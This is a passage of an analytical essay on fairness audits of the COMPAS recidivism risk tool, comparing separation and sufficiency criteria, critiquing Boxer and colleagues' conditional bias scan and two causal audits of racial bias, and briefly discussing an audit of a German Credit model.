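Suppose that in both groups a classifier flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of its flags are right. Out of 100 black defendants, 49 reoffend and the classifier flags 49 people, about 20 of them wrongly. Those 20 are among the 51 who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 38%. Out of 100 other defendants, 36 reoffend and the classifier flags 36 people, about 14 of them wrongly. Their false positive rate is 22.5%, much lower than for black defendants, even though a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups.

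The scan compares people with the same recorded attributes, which removes some of this difference. The rest remains if black defendants with the same sex, age band, charge level and band of priors still have more new arrests, and if COMPAS has other information that helps it predict this.

The two criteria give opposite results for age. COMPAS is biased against young defendants by separation, but against older men with few priors by sufficiency. Both can be true if the scores reflect only part of the difference in reoffending between age groups. About 56% of defendants under 25 reoffended, compared with 43% of older ones. (The 2023 text gives 46% for older defendants, but by its own counts that is the rate for all defendants.) Youth raises the score, so young people who don't reoffend get higher scores than older people who don't. But youth doesn't raise it enough, so among men with few priors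 and the same score, the young still reoffend more. Raising young men's scores would correct the bias against older men but worsen the bias against young defendants.

Boxer and colleagues also ran the scan with each of the other attributes as the "protected" one. Among people who didn't reoffend, COMPAS flagged 66% of those with more than five priors and 26% of the rest. This gave a separation score of 125.5, higher than the one for black defendants. Yet few people would call it bias to rate someone with a long record as riskier. A high separation score shows that risk scores differ among people with the same outcome, but the auditor has to ask why they differ before concluding that the treatment is unfair.

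### How large is the adjusted gap?

The scan compared the flag rate of black men with the rate expected given their ages, charges and priors. Neither the 2023 table nor the 2026 abstract gives that expected rate. The 19% is the unweighted flag rate of other men who didn't reoffend, so the 25-point gap between it and the 44% for black men is not the scan's estimate of bias.

We can roughly estimate a subgroup's average expected flag rate from its published scan score. The score depends on the number of people in the subgroup, their actual flag rate and their expected flag rates. The table gives the first two, so we can work backwards to the third. If all 1,168 black men had the same expected rate, it would have to be about 25% to produce their score of 100.9. Their expected rates vary, which raises the score for any given average, so the true average must be somewhat higher than 25% and the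 adjusted gap is at most about 19 points.

| Subgroup | Actual rate | Raw gap | Expectation if equal for everyone | Largest possible adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men, flagged | 44% | 25 points | 25% | 19 points |
| Under 25 with felony charges, flagged | 55% | 26 points | 17% | 38 points |
| Men 25 and over with up to five priors, reoffended | 35% | −24 points | 48% | −13 points |
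| The same, among flagged men | 52% | −15 points | 70% | −18 points |

The raw comparison overstates the gap for black men but probably understates the gap for young people. Only 60 of the 1,101 men under 25 had more than five priors, compared with about a quarter of older men. Many older defendants were therefore flagged because of their long records. Reweighting reduces their influence, so the expected flag rate for young people falls well below the raw 29%.

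In the third row, the adjustment removes much of the raw gap because the older men had lower scores. Among black women, it reverses the gap. They reoffended slightly more often than other women, at 37% against 34%, but the scan flagged them for reoffending less often than expected from their scores and other attributes.

These limits take the scan's own expectations as given. If the outcome model was wrong, the gaps are wrong too.

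### Do these data meet the assumptions?

In the race audit, the covariates have only 24 possible combinations, with an average of about 257 defendants in each. Positivity is therefore unlikely to be a serious problem for black defendants. But the categories are so broad that people within them can differ a great deal.

Suppose that, among defendants in the band of one to five priors who don't reoffend, COMPAS flags 20% of those with one or two priors and 50% of those with three to five, regardless of race. If half the black defendants in this group have three or more priors, compared with 30% of the others, COMPAS would flag 35% of the black defendants and 29% of the others. The audit would find a 6-point gap even though COMPAS treats people with the same number of priors alike. The top band has no upper limit, so it can contain larger differences in priors, and the older age band puts people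 of 26 and 60 together. ProPublica's file contains exact ages and counts of priors, so an auditor could repeat the scan with narrower bands to see how much of the gap remains.

COMPAS also uses information that the audit lacks. Boxer and colleagues cite an estimate that it relies on up to 137 variables from a questionnaire. If any of these raise scores and are more common among black defendants, they could produce a racial gap in scores among people who look identical in the data. The separation result therefore doesn't show that race itself affects the score. The missing inputs do help the sufficiency scans, because the scans couldn't detect inflated predictions if the covariates included everything COMPAS uses.

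The outcome is a new arrest, so uneven policing can distort both results. If police are more likely to catch black people who reoffend, the true gap in false positive rates is probably larger than the measured one, and the absence of a sufficiency violation is less reassuring. Boxer and colleagues acknowledge that arrest data probably misrepresent some groups and note that critics have also questioned the accuracy of the race labels.

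Some of the results rest on very few people. With men as the protected group, the sufficiency scan for predictions flagged seven Native American men aged 25 and over, one of whom reoffended. Their counterparts were two women, both of whom reoffended. The comparison scored 31.2, not far below the 41.9 for 1,168 black men in the separation scan for predictions. A group of seven can score that high only if the outcome model estimated their chance of reoffending at around 99%, presumably because it was fitted to so few Native American women. Other comparisons in the results have only one person on one side. An auditor should set a minimum size for both the subgroup and its counterparts before running the scan.

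Boxer and colleagues also left some harms unexamined, because they didn't scan for excess flags among people who did reoffend or for errors among people whom COMPAS rated as low-risk. They chose their comparisons to match earlier research, but they encourage anyone auditing such a tool in practice to cover these cases too.

### Audits that treat race as the treatment

Two other audits of COMPAS estimate an effect of race directly. Khademi and Honavar (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction*, used 3,373 records from ProPublica's data on violent reoffending. They matched 1,893 black defendants with similar white defendants and estimated the ATT of race on whether COMPAS predicted reoffending. They didn't hold actual reoffending equal, so their estimate is closer to a measure of conditional demographic parity than of separation.

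They tried four ways of matching. Two of these used a *caliper*, a limit on how far apart the propensity scores of matched people can be:

| Matching method | White defendants used | Odds of a prediction of reoffending, black compared with white | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 780 | 2.08 times | 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbor with caliper | 910 | 1.29 times | 0.257 |
| Mahalanobis distance with caliper | 852 | 1.39 times | 0.253 |
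| Full matching | 1,447 | 1.87 times | 0.005 |

Full matching sorts people into sets that contain members of both groups and weights them accordingly, so it resembles inverse-odds weighting more than the other methods do. It also used the most data and balanced the propensity scores as well as any other method. Its estimate of 1.87 is therefore the best of the four, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.9.

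Khademi and Honavar call their evidence strong, although two of the four estimates could easily be due to chance. They speculate that the calipers excluded people who mattered for the result. Their table makes this doubtful. Every method matched all 1,893 black defendants, and both caliper methods used more white defendants than plain nearest-neighbor matching. The four estimates also conflict less than they appear to from their p-values, because their confidence intervals overlap widely.

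They then used Rosenbaum bounds to test for hidden factors. They report that the results hold even if a hidden factor multiplies the odds of being black by 5.5 to 9, depending on the method. This range includes values of 7.5 and 8 for the two estimates that weren't significant. Those estimates had no significance to lose, so the test must have concerned something other than the estimates in the table, and it is weak evidence that they are robust.

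Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used a much larger file of 60,789 COMPAS records and compared black people with everyone else:

| Method | Estimated effect of being black | Estimated effect of being Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Matching, three versions | 0.12 to 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Causal forest | 0.12 | 0.05 |

A *causal forest* averages many decision trees that estimate how an effect varies between kinds of people. The weighting estimate covers the whole population, while the matching estimates are for the protected group. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai interpret the first column to mean that risk scores are 12% to 19% higher for black people than for otherwise similar people. They argue that their methods overcome the criticisms of ProPublica's analysis because the methods are causal.

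That claim is too strong. They say they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables leaves out the number of prior offenses, which the critics said explained the disparity. The list does include a recommended level of supervision. If that recommendation is based on the COMPAS score, controlling for it would hide part of any real gap.

The sample also has fewer people than records. A third of the records are scores for the risk of missing court, a third for reoffending and a third for violence, so most people probably appear three times. If the analysis treated these records as independent, its standard errors are too small.

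All these audits find higher scores for black defendants after some adjustment, but they estimate different quantities. The scan compares people who didn't reoffend, Khademi and Honavar report odds for everyone, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's estimates come from a different file. None of the audits can separate race from everything else that goes into the score.

### German Credit

The 2026 version of Conditional Bias Scan adds a second audit, of a model trained on German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan records. In the abstract, Boxer and colleagues report statistically significant intersectional biases in the model's predictions but do not say which groups are affected or how large the gaps are.

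In earlier work on these data, *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) divided one group's rate of favorable credit decisions by another's, with groups defined by origin. The ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.87. The survey concludes that the data don't establish discrimination because the ratio isn't significantly below 0.8, a common legal threshold. But the interval also excludes 1, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The ratio can't confirm or contradict the scan's result, because it describes the recorded credit decisions, whereas the scan audited a model trained on them, and because it doesn't account for differences between the applicants.

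German Credit also has fewer than a sixth as many records as the COMPAS data, so it is less able to support a search across intersections. A subgroup defined by three or four attributes may contain only a few dozen applicants, and the weights can further reduce the effective number of counterparts.
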